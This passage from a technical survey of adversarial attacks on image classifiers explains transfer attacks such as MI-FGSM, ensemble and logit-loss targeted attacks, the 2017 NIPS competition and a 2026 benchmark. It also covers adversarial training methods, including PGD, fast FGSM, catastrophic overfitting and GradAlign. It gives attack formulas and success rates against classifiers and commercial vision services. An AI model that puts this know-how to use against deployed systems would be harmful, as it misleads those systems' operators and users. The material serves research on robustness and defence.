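### Momentum

Dong and colleagues changed BIM so that each step depends on all the gradients so far. Their momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM) keeps a running total, g, which starts at zero:

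$$g_{n+1} = \mu\, g_n + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_n,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_n,y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{n+1} = x_n + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{n+1})$$

The attack divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values, because gradients vary greatly in size from step to step. The decay factor μ sets how much of the previous running total each step keeps. With μ = 0 the method is BIM. Transfer was best with μ = 1, which gives every past gradient the same weight. The step size α is ε divided by the number of steps, so the total perturbation cannot exceed ε.

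If the scaled gradient for one pixel value is 0.003 at the first step and −0.001 at the next two, BIM moves the value up once and then down twice. With μ = 1, MI-FGSM's running totals are 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001, so it moves the value up all three times.

Dong and colleagues compared non-targeted attacks at ε = 16, with ten steps for the two iterative methods. They used 1,000 images that all the networks classified correctly when clean. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the success rates were:

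| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| BIM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Each of the four networks also served as the surrogate for the other three. Over all 12 pairs, the average success rates were 29% for FGSM, 24% for BIM and 52% for MI-FGSM. Adding momentum therefore made an iterative attack transfer about twice as often as either older method, without weakening it on the surrogate. MI-FGSM transferred much less often to networks with ensemble adversarial training, a defence that trains a network partly on adversarial images from other networks. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, it fooled three such networks on only 8% to 15% of images.

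Momentum may help because it changes the image more, rather than because it helps the attack escape poor local maxima. With these step sizes, a pixel value reaches the limit of the budget only if every step moves it in the same direction. BIM often reverses direction, so its images end up closer to the originals than FGSM's. Dong and colleagues found that MI-FGSM's steps were more consistent in direction than BIM's, and acknowledged that the resulting larger L2 change might itself improve transfer.

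A test with several surrogates gives better evidence for overfitting. Dong and colleagues attacked three of the networks at once and tried the images on the fourth. FGSM's success rate on the unseen network now averaged 40%, BIM's 58% and MI-FGSM's 79%. BIM overtook FGSM even without momentum, as expected if it had been overfitting, since a change that exploits a quirk of one network is unlikely to fool three. If BIM had trailed FGSM only because it makes smaller changes, adding surrogates would not obviously reverse the order.

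### The 2017 competition

The research group Google Brain organised a public test of such attacks for the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* describes the three tracks: non-targeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Entrants submitted programs, which the organisers ran against one another. Attackers could not query the defences, so they had to rely on transfer or guess correctly which networks the defenders would use.

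The final round used 5,000 new images that the organisers had kept secret. They divided the images into batches of 100 and drew each batch's budget at random from ε = 4, 8, 12 or 16. Each attack received the budget and, in the targeted track, a target class for each image. It had 500 seconds per batch. The organisers clipped any change that exceeded the budget and then ran every defence on the resulting images.

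For N images and a set D of defences, with x′ₖ the altered version of image k, the two attack scores were

$$S_{\text{non-targeted}} = \frac{1}{|D|N}\sum_{d \in D}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(x'_k) \neq y_k\big], \qquad S_{\text{targeted}} = \frac{1}{|D|N}\sum_{d \in D}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(x'_k) = t_k\big]$$

Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A defence's score was its average accuracy over the images from all the attacks in both tracks. When scoring one side, the organisers ignored any program from the other side that crashed or ran out of time on some images.

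| Track | Entries | Winning score | Organisers' best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted attack | 91 | 0.782 | 0.346 (FGSM) |
| Targeted attack | 65 | 0.402 | 0.200 (20-step targeted BIM) |
| Defence | 107 | 0.953 | 0.773 (ensemble adversarial training) |

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University that included Dong, won all three tracks. Its non-targeted entry ran ten steps of MI-FGSM against eight networks at once, three of them trained with ensemble adversarial training. Judging by the raw scores, it faced 105 defences, or 525,000 combinations of image and defence, and caused an error in 410,363 of them. FGSM ranked 44th. It took 17 seconds per batch, against 423 for the winner, but speed earned no points.

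An entry's results could differ greatly from its average depending on the opponent. TSAIL's non-targeted attack fooled the most resistant defence on only 13.6% of images, while the attack by the runner-up, Sangxia Huang, fooled every defence on at least 34.1%. TSAIL's winning defence, a network that removes adversarial noise before classification, had 95.3% accuracy on average but 11.8% against the attack that worked best on it. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, ranked 24th.

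The winning targeted score was about half the winning non-targeted score, and even that probably overstates how well targeted attacks transferred. TSAIL reported "no transferability" in its targeted images and therefore aimed them at several commonly used networks. For budgets below 8, it gave two-thirds of the weight to an Inception-ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training. The second-placed defence and the organisers' baseline were both built on that same public network. Many of the targeted successes may therefore have come from attacking the network a defence used, or a closely related one, rather than from transfer to an unseen model.

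Huang's non-targeted entry applied small random changes of perspective to the image before computing each gradient, so that the attack would not depend on exact pixel positions. In a test at ε = 16, this attack fooled an unseen Inception v4 on 91.7% of images. Huang left the technique out of the targeted entry because it severely reduced the success of targeted attacks even on the surrogates, which usually gave a wrong label other than the target.

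### Chosen labels and several surrogates

Liu and colleagues found the same obstacle in 2016. Their iterative targeted attack always produced the chosen label on the surrogate, but it did so for only 0% to 4% of images on the other networks. Larger changes to the images did not help. The best rate was 10%, even when a success only required the target to be among the second network's top five classes.

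Single-step targeted attacks did no better, mostly because they had already failed on the surrogate. In the anemone fish maps, each network predicted at most 21 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels across the whole plane, so a single step could reach only a few labels.

Liu and colleagues then attacked four networks together and kept the fifth unseen. They averaged the probabilities that the K surrogates gave to the target class and minimised

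$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_t^{(i)}(x')\right)$$

Here p_t^{(i)} is the target's probability on surrogate i. The unseen network now gave the chosen label on 38% to 46% of images if it was a ResNet, 24% if it was VGG-16 and 11% if it was GoogLeNet. The VGG-16 and GoogLeNet figures are probably the better guide to an unfamiliar network, because each unseen ResNet had two other ResNets among its surrogates. The attacks changed pixels by about 30 brightness levels on average, nearly double the maximum allowed by ε = 16. Non-targeted attacks using the same kind of ensemble changed them by only about 17 levels and fooled the unseen network on 94% to 100% of images.

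The targeted images did not always fool the surrogates either, because averaging probabilities gives little weight to a network that is hard to fool. Suppose one surrogate gives the target a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001. The average is about 0.45, and the loss is 0.80. Raising the second probability tenfold, to 0.01, barely changes the loss. If the attack averages the two losses instead, the same change lowers the result from 3.5 to 2.4. FatFingers, which came third in the competition's targeted track, found that averaging losses reached more targets than averaging probabilities in the same number of steps.

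A third method averages the logits and computes one loss from the result. Dong and colleagues found that this worked best for non-targeted attacks. When Inception v3 was the unseen model, MI-FGSM fooled it on 87.9% of images by averaging logits, compared with 83.3% by averaging probabilities and 81.9% by averaging losses.

The targeted attacks used six surrogate models and a budget of ε = 48, three times the usual one. On unseen networks with ordinary training, FGSM reached the target class on at most 0.5% of images, BIM on 3% to 9%, and MI-FGSM on 11% to 18%. Momentum therefore roughly doubled or tripled BIM's success rate, which was very low to begin with. On networks with ensemble adversarial training, MI-FGSM succeeded on less than 1% of images.

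Liu and colleagues also tested a commercial service, Clarifai, without knowing its networks, training data or full list of labels. They judged the results by eye because Clarifai's labels differed from ImageNet's. Of the targeted images made using four surrogate models, 76% received labels irrelevant to the original photograph, but only 18% received labels close to the target. With VGG-16 as the only surrogate, the figures were 57% and 2%.

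### More iterations and a different loss

By 2020 researchers regarded targeted transfer as so difficult that the leading methods trained extra networks for every target class. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, argued that simple attacks had looked weak partly because researchers stopped them too early. Experiments usually allowed 20 steps or fewer, following the practice for non-targeted attacks. Those attacks reach their best transfer quickly, while targeted attacks kept improving for much longer.

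Extra steps help only if the attack does not overfit. Zhao and colleagues combined momentum with two other techniques. One smooths the gradient over neighbouring pixels, which approximates attacking many slightly shifted copies of the image. The other randomly resizes the image and adds a border before computing each gradient, so that the surrogate receives a different version each time. Random resizing alone gave substantial targeted transfer, while momentum or smoothing alone made little difference.

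This is hard to reconcile with Huang's experience in the competition, where random transformations ruined targeted attacks. The two used different transformations, but the time limit probably explains part of the discrepancy. Each randomly transformed image gives a slightly different gradient, and a targeted attack needs many steps to average out those differences.

Zhao and colleagues also changed the loss. As a targeted attack succeeds, the target's probability approaches 1 and the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the target's logit approaches zero:

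$$\frac{\partial J(x',t)}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1$$

At p_t = 0.5 the slope is −0.5, and at p_t = 0.999 it is −0.001. They replaced cross-entropy with the negative of the target's logit:

$$L(x') = -z_t(x'), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = -1$$

This slope never shrinks, so the attack keeps raising the target's score long after the surrogate assigns the image the target label. They compared the two losses at ε = 16, using all three transfer techniques. The table gives targeted success on the unseen network after 20 and 300 steps.

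| Surrogate and unseen network | Cross-entropy, 20 | Cross-entropy, 300 | Logit, 20 | Logit, 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 26.9% | 42.6% | 29.3% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 17.3% | 30.4% | 24.0% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 to Inception v3 | 2.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 9.4% |
| VGG-16 to ResNet-50 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 11.2% |
| Inception v3 to ResNet-50 | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 2.9% |

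When attacks made on ResNet-50 were tested on DenseNet-121, the two losses performed almost equally after 20 steps, but the logit loss was 30 percentage points ahead after 300, so a short test would have missed most of its advantage. The choice of networks mattered even more. The same attack had a success rate of 72.5% on DenseNet-121 but only 9.4% on Inception v3, and almost nothing transferred when Inception v3 was the surrogate.

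The vanishing gradient cannot fully explain why the logit loss works better. The attack takes sign steps, which depend only on the gradient's direction, and the momentum formula rescales every gradient. A gradient a thousand times smaller therefore produces the same step, unless computer arithmetic rounds it to zero.

The gradients of the two losses also point in different directions. Suppose the target is "truck" and the surrogate gives truck a probability of 0.99, dog 0.009 and cat 0.001. After rescaling, cross-entropy puts a weight of 1 on raising the truck logit, 0.9 on lowering dog and 0.1 on lowering cat. The logit loss only raises truck. Much of the cross-entropy gradient therefore goes to lowering the surrogate's second most likely class, which may differ in another network. This explanation fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the Carlini-Wagner loss, which also uses logits but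 subtracts the highest competing one, transferred consistently worse than the plain logit loss.

The best loss also depends on the target, so testing only easy targets can give the wrong ranking for hard ones. When the target was the class that ranked second on the clean image, cross-entropy succeeded 89.9% of the time and the logit loss 83.8%. When the target was the lowest-ranked of the 1,000 classes, cross-entropy fell to 25.1% and the logit loss to 52.8%.

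With enough surrogate models, the simple logit attack could match attacks that need far more computation. Using four ResNets, it made an unseen DenseNet-121 predict the target class 99.4% of the time, compared with 92.9% for a method that trains an image generator for each target class. With one ResNet, the generator method did slightly better, at 79.6% compared with 75.9% for the logit attack.

Zhao and colleagues also sent 100 targeted images, made on four kinds of network, to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns up to ten labels. The target appeared among the labels for 18% of images with the logit loss and 7% with cross-entropy. The true class disappeared from the list for 51% of images with either loss, so a non-targeted score would have shown no difference between the two.

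When Zhao and colleagues removed the perturbation budget, the changes began to resemble objects of the target class. They concluded that targeted transfer relies on features that different networks share and people can recognise, whereas a non-targeted attack can succeed by disturbing features that people would not notice. That would help explain why it is harder to make an unseen model output a chosen label than to make it err, since many different changes can cause an error, but a targeted image must contain features that several networks associate with the chosen label.

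### Transfer rates in 2026

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, published in February 2026, is the broadest recent comparison and tests more than 100 attacks under common settings. Most of the attacks use ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ε = 16/255 and 1,000 ImageNet-style images. Non-targeted attacks run for 10 steps and targeted attacks for 300.

Plain BIM still transfers worse than FGSM. Averaged over seven unseen networks without defences, FGSM caused errors on 29% of images, BIM on 20% and MI-FGSM on 34%. Newer iterative attacks transfer much better than all three. MEF, the best of those that modify the gradient, searches for images whose neighbours are also adversarial, and averaged 87%. OPS, which computes gradients on many randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the image, averaged 96%. The 2016 advice to use a single step for black-box attacks therefore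 no longer holds when the attacker has more computation available.

Extra surrogates still help the older methods. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, MI-FGSM averaged 23% success on four transformers, a newer type of image network. Using four convolutional networks, the type that includes ResNets and Inception, raised the average to 54%. But OPS reached 95% on the same transformers with ResNet-50 alone, so a non-targeted attacker no longer needs an ensemble.

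Targeted rates vary much more between methods than non-targeted rates do. The benchmark includes both targeted and non-targeted results for five attacks that compute gradients on transformed images. The averages below again cover the seven unseen networks without defences.

| Attack | Transformation | Non-targeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| STM | Blends in copies with a different visual style | 79% | 15% |
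| DeCoWA | Warps the image elastically | 82% | 26% |
| BSR | Shuffles and rotates blocks of the image | 84% | 27% |
| L2T | Learns which transformations to combine at each step | 85% | 78% |
| OPS | Combines many random transformations and perturbations | 96% | 24% |

Four of the attacks lose most of their success when they have to produce a chosen label, even with 30 times as many steps. L2T loses very little, and its targeted rate ranges from 94% on the easiest of the seven networks to 42% on the hardest, a transformer. According to the benchmark's text, methods designed for targeted attacks did best, but its figures do not support this. L2T, which was designed for non-targeted attacks, beat Everywhere Attack, the best method of the same kind designed for targeted attacks, which averaged 54%.

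How attacks rank depends heavily on the experimental set-up. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) reported an average gain of 6% over ODI, an older attack that pastes the image onto random three-dimensional objects. In the 2026 benchmark, ODI averaged 22% on the seven networks and the newer attack only 5%. The reversal may be because the 2022 experiments combined the new attack with several other techniques, while the benchmark tested each method largely on its own.

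An attacker can also improve a finished adversarial image. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) keeps adjusting the image on the surrogate and averages the versions produced along the way. This raised the targeted success rate of a cross-entropy attack from 11.3% to 50.3% from DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, but only from 3.9% to 13.6% from ResNet-50 to Inception v3. Weak attacks gained the most, so these gains cannot simply be added to those of the strongest attacks.

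Defences widen the gap between non-targeted and targeted success. The benchmark includes an adversarially trained network, a method that classifies many noisy copies of the image, and two methods that first clean the image with another network. These four defences misclassified 40% to 80% of L2T's non-targeted images, but assigned the chosen class to less than 3% of its targeted images. The adversarially trained network was wrong on about 40% of images even under plain BIM, which suggests that it misclassifies many of them without any attack and that L2T did not cause all of the non-targeted errors.

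The fifth defence, the denoiser that won the 2017 competition, now offers little protection. L2T's targeted images got through it 87% of the time.

The benchmark's results for OPS contradict this picture. It lists targeted success rates of 36% to 49% against the four defences that stopped nearly every other targeted attack, but only 13% to 34% against undefended networks. Defended networks are unlikely to be easier to steer to a chosen class. The figures would make more sense if this row also counted some misclassifications into classes other than the target, and the benchmark's text says that all the targeted attacks had limited success against defences.

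## From 2016: training classifiers against single-step and iterative attacks

The most direct defence against adversarial images is adversarial training, which adds them to the training data with their correct labels. The images have to come from the classifier's current gradients, so the developer must keep making new ones during training. A single-step attack doubles the number of gradient computations per update, while a ten-step attack multiplies it by eleven, so researchers tried single-step attacks first. The resulting classifiers resisted single-step attacks well but iterative ones hardly at all, and much of the later work has tried to get the protection of iterative training with only as much computation as single-step training.

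### Single-step training on ImageNet

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 in batches of 32 images and replaced half of each batch with adversarial images made with the one-step least-likely-class method. Each adversarial image had 0.3 times the weight of a clean one in the loss, so the adversarial half made up 23% of the total weight. They drew ε at random for each image, up to 16, because networks trained with a fixed ε became robust only to that value.

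The table gives accuracy on the ImageNet validation images. The attacks use ε = 16, and the iterative results come from slightly earlier in training.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One-step least-likely-class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| BIM | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under the single-step attack almost to the clean level. When the same attack took 20 small steps instead of one large one, accuracy was 1.5%. Under BIM, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

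Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative attacks. This took a lot of computation, did not make the network robust, and noticeably lowered clean accuracy. They suggested that robustness might require much larger networks.

### Label leaking

After training on FGSM images, the network classified 88.7% of FGSM images correctly at ε = 8, compared with 76.6% of clean images. This is strange because an attack should not make images easier to classify.

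Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its change, so the change contains information about the label. In a linear classifier with two classes, for example, the gradient of the loss has the same signs for every image of the first class and the opposite signs for every image of the second. FGSM therefore adds one fixed pattern to all images of the first class and its reverse to all images of the second. A network that recognises the pattern can identify the label from it alone. In a deep network the pattern varies from image to image, but it is apparently still regular enough to recognise.

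The least-likely-class method avoids the problem because it computes its change from only the clean image and the network, so the change carries no information about the true label beyond what the clean image already contains. A network trained and tested with this method scored 73.4% at ε = 8, below its clean accuracy of 77.3%. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their changes are more varied and harder to predict.

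Kurakin and colleagues suggested using the network's most likely label instead of the true label when testing with FGSM, but this version is a poor choice for training. In their comparison of single-step methods at ε = 16, training with it raised accuracy under FGSM only from 36.7% to 40.0%, while training with attacks aimed at the least likely class or a random class raised it to about 72%.

Label leaking can make a network look more robust than it is, but it does not explain the failure against iterative attacks. The network that scored 73.9% and 1.5% was trained on examples from the least-likely-class method, which does not leak labels.

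### How single-step training can bend the loss

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) gave a better explanation in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. Ideally, adversarial training would lower the highest loss anywhere within the perturbation budget, but single-step training lowers the loss only at the image the single-step attack produces. A network can achieve this by becoming robust, or by changing its loss surface so that the gradient leads the attack to a harmless image. Both solutions give a low training loss, and the training objective does not favour the robust one.

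An image with one pixel is enough to show the difference. Let d be the change to the pixel value, with a budget of 0.1. Suppose the change raises the loss by

$$L(d) = 4d - 60d^2, \qquad |d| \leq 0.1$$

and that the classifier makes an error whenever L is above 0.05. The slope at the clean image is 4, so FGSM increases the pixel value by the full 0.1, with a predicted rise in loss of 0.4. But the loss peaks at d = 0.033 and then falls. At d = 0.1, L is −0.2, so the FGSM image is easier to classify than the clean one.

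An iterative attack with steps of 0.01 reaches L = 0.034, then 0.056, then about 0.066. It then moves back and forth around the peak. Every change between about 0.017 and 0.05 causes an error, but FGSM training images never contain changes of that size.

This is gradient masking. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* defines the term as a class of defence mechanisms, but here it is an unintended by-product of training on an attack that depends on the network's own gradient.

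Tramèr and colleagues looked for such bending in the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. On 1,000 test images, they compared the loss from the single-step attack with that from an iterative one. The single-step attack achieved 19% of the iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained one. The gradient's average size was larger after adversarial training, 0.17 compared with 0.10, so the single-step attack was weaker because of the gradient's direction, not because the gradient had vanished.

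They also designed a single-step attack that first moves away from the clean image at random. With a random step of size α and target class t, it computes

$$x_r = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(n), \qquad x' = x_r - (\varepsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_r,t)\big)$$

where n is random noise with the same distribution for every pixel value. The attack still computes only one gradient, but it does so outside the distorted area around the clean image. The non-targeted version, R+FGSM, uses the true label and adds the second step instead of subtracting it.

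The table gives error rates on 10,000 ImageNet images with ε = 16 and α = 8. Both networks misclassified 22% of clean images. The first three attacks target the least likely class, and the last row uses adversarial images generated on Inception v4 with a single-step attack.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random start, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
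| Two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| One step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |

On the adversarially trained network, the random start raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. It also caused more errors than an attack with two gradient steps, so a random first step was more useful than a step along the network's own gradient. Adversarial images made using an unrelated network also caused more errors than those made using the network itself. A robust network would not behave this way, since an attacker who can read its gradients should do better than one who cannot.

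Adversarial training had also led the network to produce weaker single-step adversarial images, rather than simply teaching it to resist strong ones. Images made on the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary Inception v3 36.4% of the time, compared with 43.8% for images made on Inception v4.

### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues' remedy was ensemble adversarial training, which alternates the source of adversarial images between the network being trained and several fixed, pre-trained networks. The network being trained cannot weaken attacks computed on the fixed networks by distorting its own loss surface.

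They tested this on Inception v3 with 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in the training. The table gives error rates at ε = 16, and the last column shows the rate for the most successful of the 20 attacks.

| Training | Clean images | White-box, one step | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Single-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
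| Ensemble, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Ensemble, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

Ensemble training lowered the error rate on transferred images by about 7 percentage points compared with single-step adversarial training. Adding a third fixed network hardly helped, so most of the benefit came from generating the attacks on networks other than the one being trained, not from a greater variety of images.

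The defence works only against an attacker who cannot read the network's gradients. White-box iterative attacks succeeded about as often as before. An Inception-ResNet v2 trained this way came first in an early round of the 2017 competition, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. After Tramèr and colleagues released it, attackers could use it as a surrogate, and its average fell to 77.3% in the final round. The transfer tests are also dated, because the strongest transferred attack was FGSM and newer iterative attacks transfer far better.

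### Training on PGD

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from the ideal objective and asked how closely an attack could approximate it. With θ for the network's parameters, they wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} J_\theta(x',y)\Big]$$

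In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the image within the budget that has the highest loss. In the outer minimisation, the developer chooses parameters that make this highest loss small on average. If some parameters brought that average near zero, no attack within the budget could succeed, whatever method it used.

For the inner problem, they used PGD, which repeats BIM's update from a random starting point within the budget. After k steps, the developer computes the gradient of the loss at the final image with respect to the parameters θ and updates them. Danskin's theorem supports this procedure. It implies that a parameter step that lowers the loss at the worst image also lowers the worst-case loss, if the step is small. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Neither assumption holds for deep networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

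The approach depends on PGD coming close to the true maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different images, about as far apart as random points within the budget, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find a much higher loss, so robustness to PGD would mean robustness to all such attacks.

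The experiment is good evidence that restarting PGD gains little on those images, but it cannot rule out a rare, much higher peak in the loss that every run missed. It also measures cross-entropy, which does not always rise most where the predicted label changes.

Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against a 40-step attack at ε = 0.3 and a CIFAR-10 network against a 7-step attack at ε = 8/255. The table gives white-box accuracy.

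| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, same number of steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD attack tested | 89.3% | 45.8% |

The strongest attack used 100 steps and 20 restarts on MNIST, and 20 steps on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points more than FGSM did. In the 2016 ImageNet experiment, the gap between the single-step and iterative attacks was 72 points. Training on PGD therefore made the single-step result much less misleading, although the network still misclassified more than half the images under the strongest attack.

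The MNIST result is less impressive than it appears. Tramèr and colleagues point out that turning each pixel fully black or white gives similar robustness without adversarial training. This shortcut works because MNIST digits are already almost entirely black and white, and there is no equivalent for colour photographs.

Network size also mattered. Very small MNIST networks trained on PGD examples gave every image the same label, although the same networks could learn the digits from clean images. Larger networks learned to resist the attack. This fits Kurakin and colleagues' guess that their attempt at iterative training had needed a larger network, but does not prove it, because the two groups used different data.

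Training a classifier to resist PGD requires k gradients for the attack and one for the update itself at every parameter update, so training with k = 7 takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, and with k = 40 about 41 times. When another group ran the original CIFAR-10 code on a single graphics card in 2020, it took 4,966 minutes, or nearly three and a half days.

### The return of single-step training

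In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) argued that single-step training had failed because of details in how researchers ran it. Their method starts from a random point within the budget, takes one FGSM step of size α and clips the result. It needs two gradients per update, one for the attack and one for the parameters.

They compared it with PGD and with "free" adversarial training, an earlier method by Shafahi and colleagues. Free training uses each backward pass for both the attack and the parameter update, and processes each batch several times in a row. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 against a PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

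| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Free, 8 repeats | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

Wong and colleagues describe the method as equal to PGD training in effectiveness. It matched the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published, but in Wong and colleagues' own experiments, the PGD run scored 4.6 percentage points higher than the best single-step run.

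Most of the time saved came from half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which all the methods in the table use. With these changes, PGD training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17 minutes, down from 4,966 minutes with the original code. Replacing PGD with a single step reduced the time further to 6 minutes.

Adversarial training produced real robustness, at least on small networks. For two MNIST networks, Wong and colleagues calculated the exact share of test images that no attack within ε = 0.1 could cause the network to misclassify. The share was 96.8% after single-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. Gradient masking cannot affect these figures, because the calculation does not rely on an attack to find the errors.

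On ImageNet, single-step training gave 43.4% accuracy under PGD at ε = 2/255 and 30.2% at 4/255, after 12 hours on four graphics cards. Free training gave 43.3% and 31.1% but took 52 hours.

R+FGSM already used a random start, but an MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues trained on it had only 18.0% accuracy under PGD. Wong and colleagues attributed this to the limited set of perturbations R+FGSM produces. With α = ε/2, it either leaves each pixel value unchanged or moves it by the full ε, so the network never trains on intermediate changes.

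The one-pixel curve fits this explanation. R+FGSM moves to 0.05 or −0.05 at random, and the gradient step then returns it to 0, where there is no error. With a uniformly random start and a step of 0.125, one start in eight ends in the range that causes errors, so training now penalizes bending the loss this way. With a step of 0.2, every start ends at 0.1 or −0.1, and the attack misses the errors again. This matches the collapse at α = 16/255, where the step is also twice the budget.

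### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues called the failures in their table catastrophic overfitting. The network first becomes fairly robust. Then, within one or two epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy under PGD falls to zero while its accuracy under FGSM stays high. A developer who checks only the attack used in training would miss the failure. As a remedy, Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch after each epoch and stopped training if accuracy suddenly fell. For FGSM without a random start, this kept robust accuracy at 38.9%, but clean accuracy was only 71.1%.

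Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, showed that the problem still occurs with a random start, but at larger perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10, a random start raised the largest budget at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255. At 10/255, robust accuracy was zero.

They also disputed the explanation based on variety. They trained a network on PGD images after rounding every pixel change to +ε or −ε, and it had 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training. The one-pixel curve makes variety look more important than it is, because one pixel has only two extreme values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and therefore 2^3072 extreme combinations, and an iterative attack can search among them for a harmful one.

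Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that a random start helps because it makes the average change smaller. The gradient predicts the effect of a smaller change more accurately. After clipping, a step of 10/255 from a random start gives a change with about the same L2 size as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. With early stopping, training with plain FGSM steps of 7/255 gave 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for the random start.

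To follow the collapse, they measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at a clean image and the gradient at a random point u nearby:

$$\cos\big(\nabla_x J(x,y),\; \nabla_x J(x+u,y)\big)$$

Gradient alignment is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In one run at ε = 8/255, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7% and average alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

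Andriushchenko and Flammarion found the same failure in a very small network with a single layer of four filters, each of which responds to a small pattern anywhere in the image. After the collapse, one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified fine noise. Switching that filter off raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

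GradAlign adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 even at a perturbation size of 32/255 and narrowed the gap to training with 10-step PGD. But the penalty depends on a gradient, so training has to compute the gradient of a gradient and takes about three times as long as FGSM training. Each update takes roughly as long as six ordinary gradient computations, compared with eight for seven-step PGD, so GradAlign loses much of FGSM's speed advantage.

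Training with two-step PGD also collapsed, although at larger perturbation budgets than training with FGSM. Adding GradAlign prevented the collapse at 16/255. Success depends on whether the training attack still finds images with a high loss, and two steps are sometimes too few for that.

### Explanations and remedies from 2026

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, examined collapsed networks at budgets other than the one used in training. A network trained with FGSM at 8/255 had high accuracy under FGSM at 6/255 but much lower accuracy at 2/255. This real network shows the same pattern as the one-pixel curve, with errors close to the clean image and a safe region further out. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting. It resembles Kurakin and colleagues' observation that networks trained at a fixed ε became robust only to that value.

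Their remedy is to adjust the step size. Let g be the gradient at the start of the attack, g′ the gradient after a step of size α₀ in the direction of g's signs, and

$$v = \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,g'_i}{\sum_i |g_i|}, \qquad \alpha^* = \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}$$

If the loss is linear, the gradient does not change, so v is 1 and the attack can take the largest step allowed. If the loss curves downward, v is smaller and the step is shorter. On the one-pixel curve, the gradient is 4 at the clean image and −8 after a step of 0.1, so v is −2 and α* is 0.033, where the loss peaks.

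SORA, their training method, approximates this calculation with almost no extra computation. Training already computes a backward pass at the adversarial image to update the parameters, and that pass can also provide g′. SORA fixes α₀ at 0.02, averages v over recent batches and uses the result for the next batch. It then draws a separate step between 0 and α* for each pixel value.

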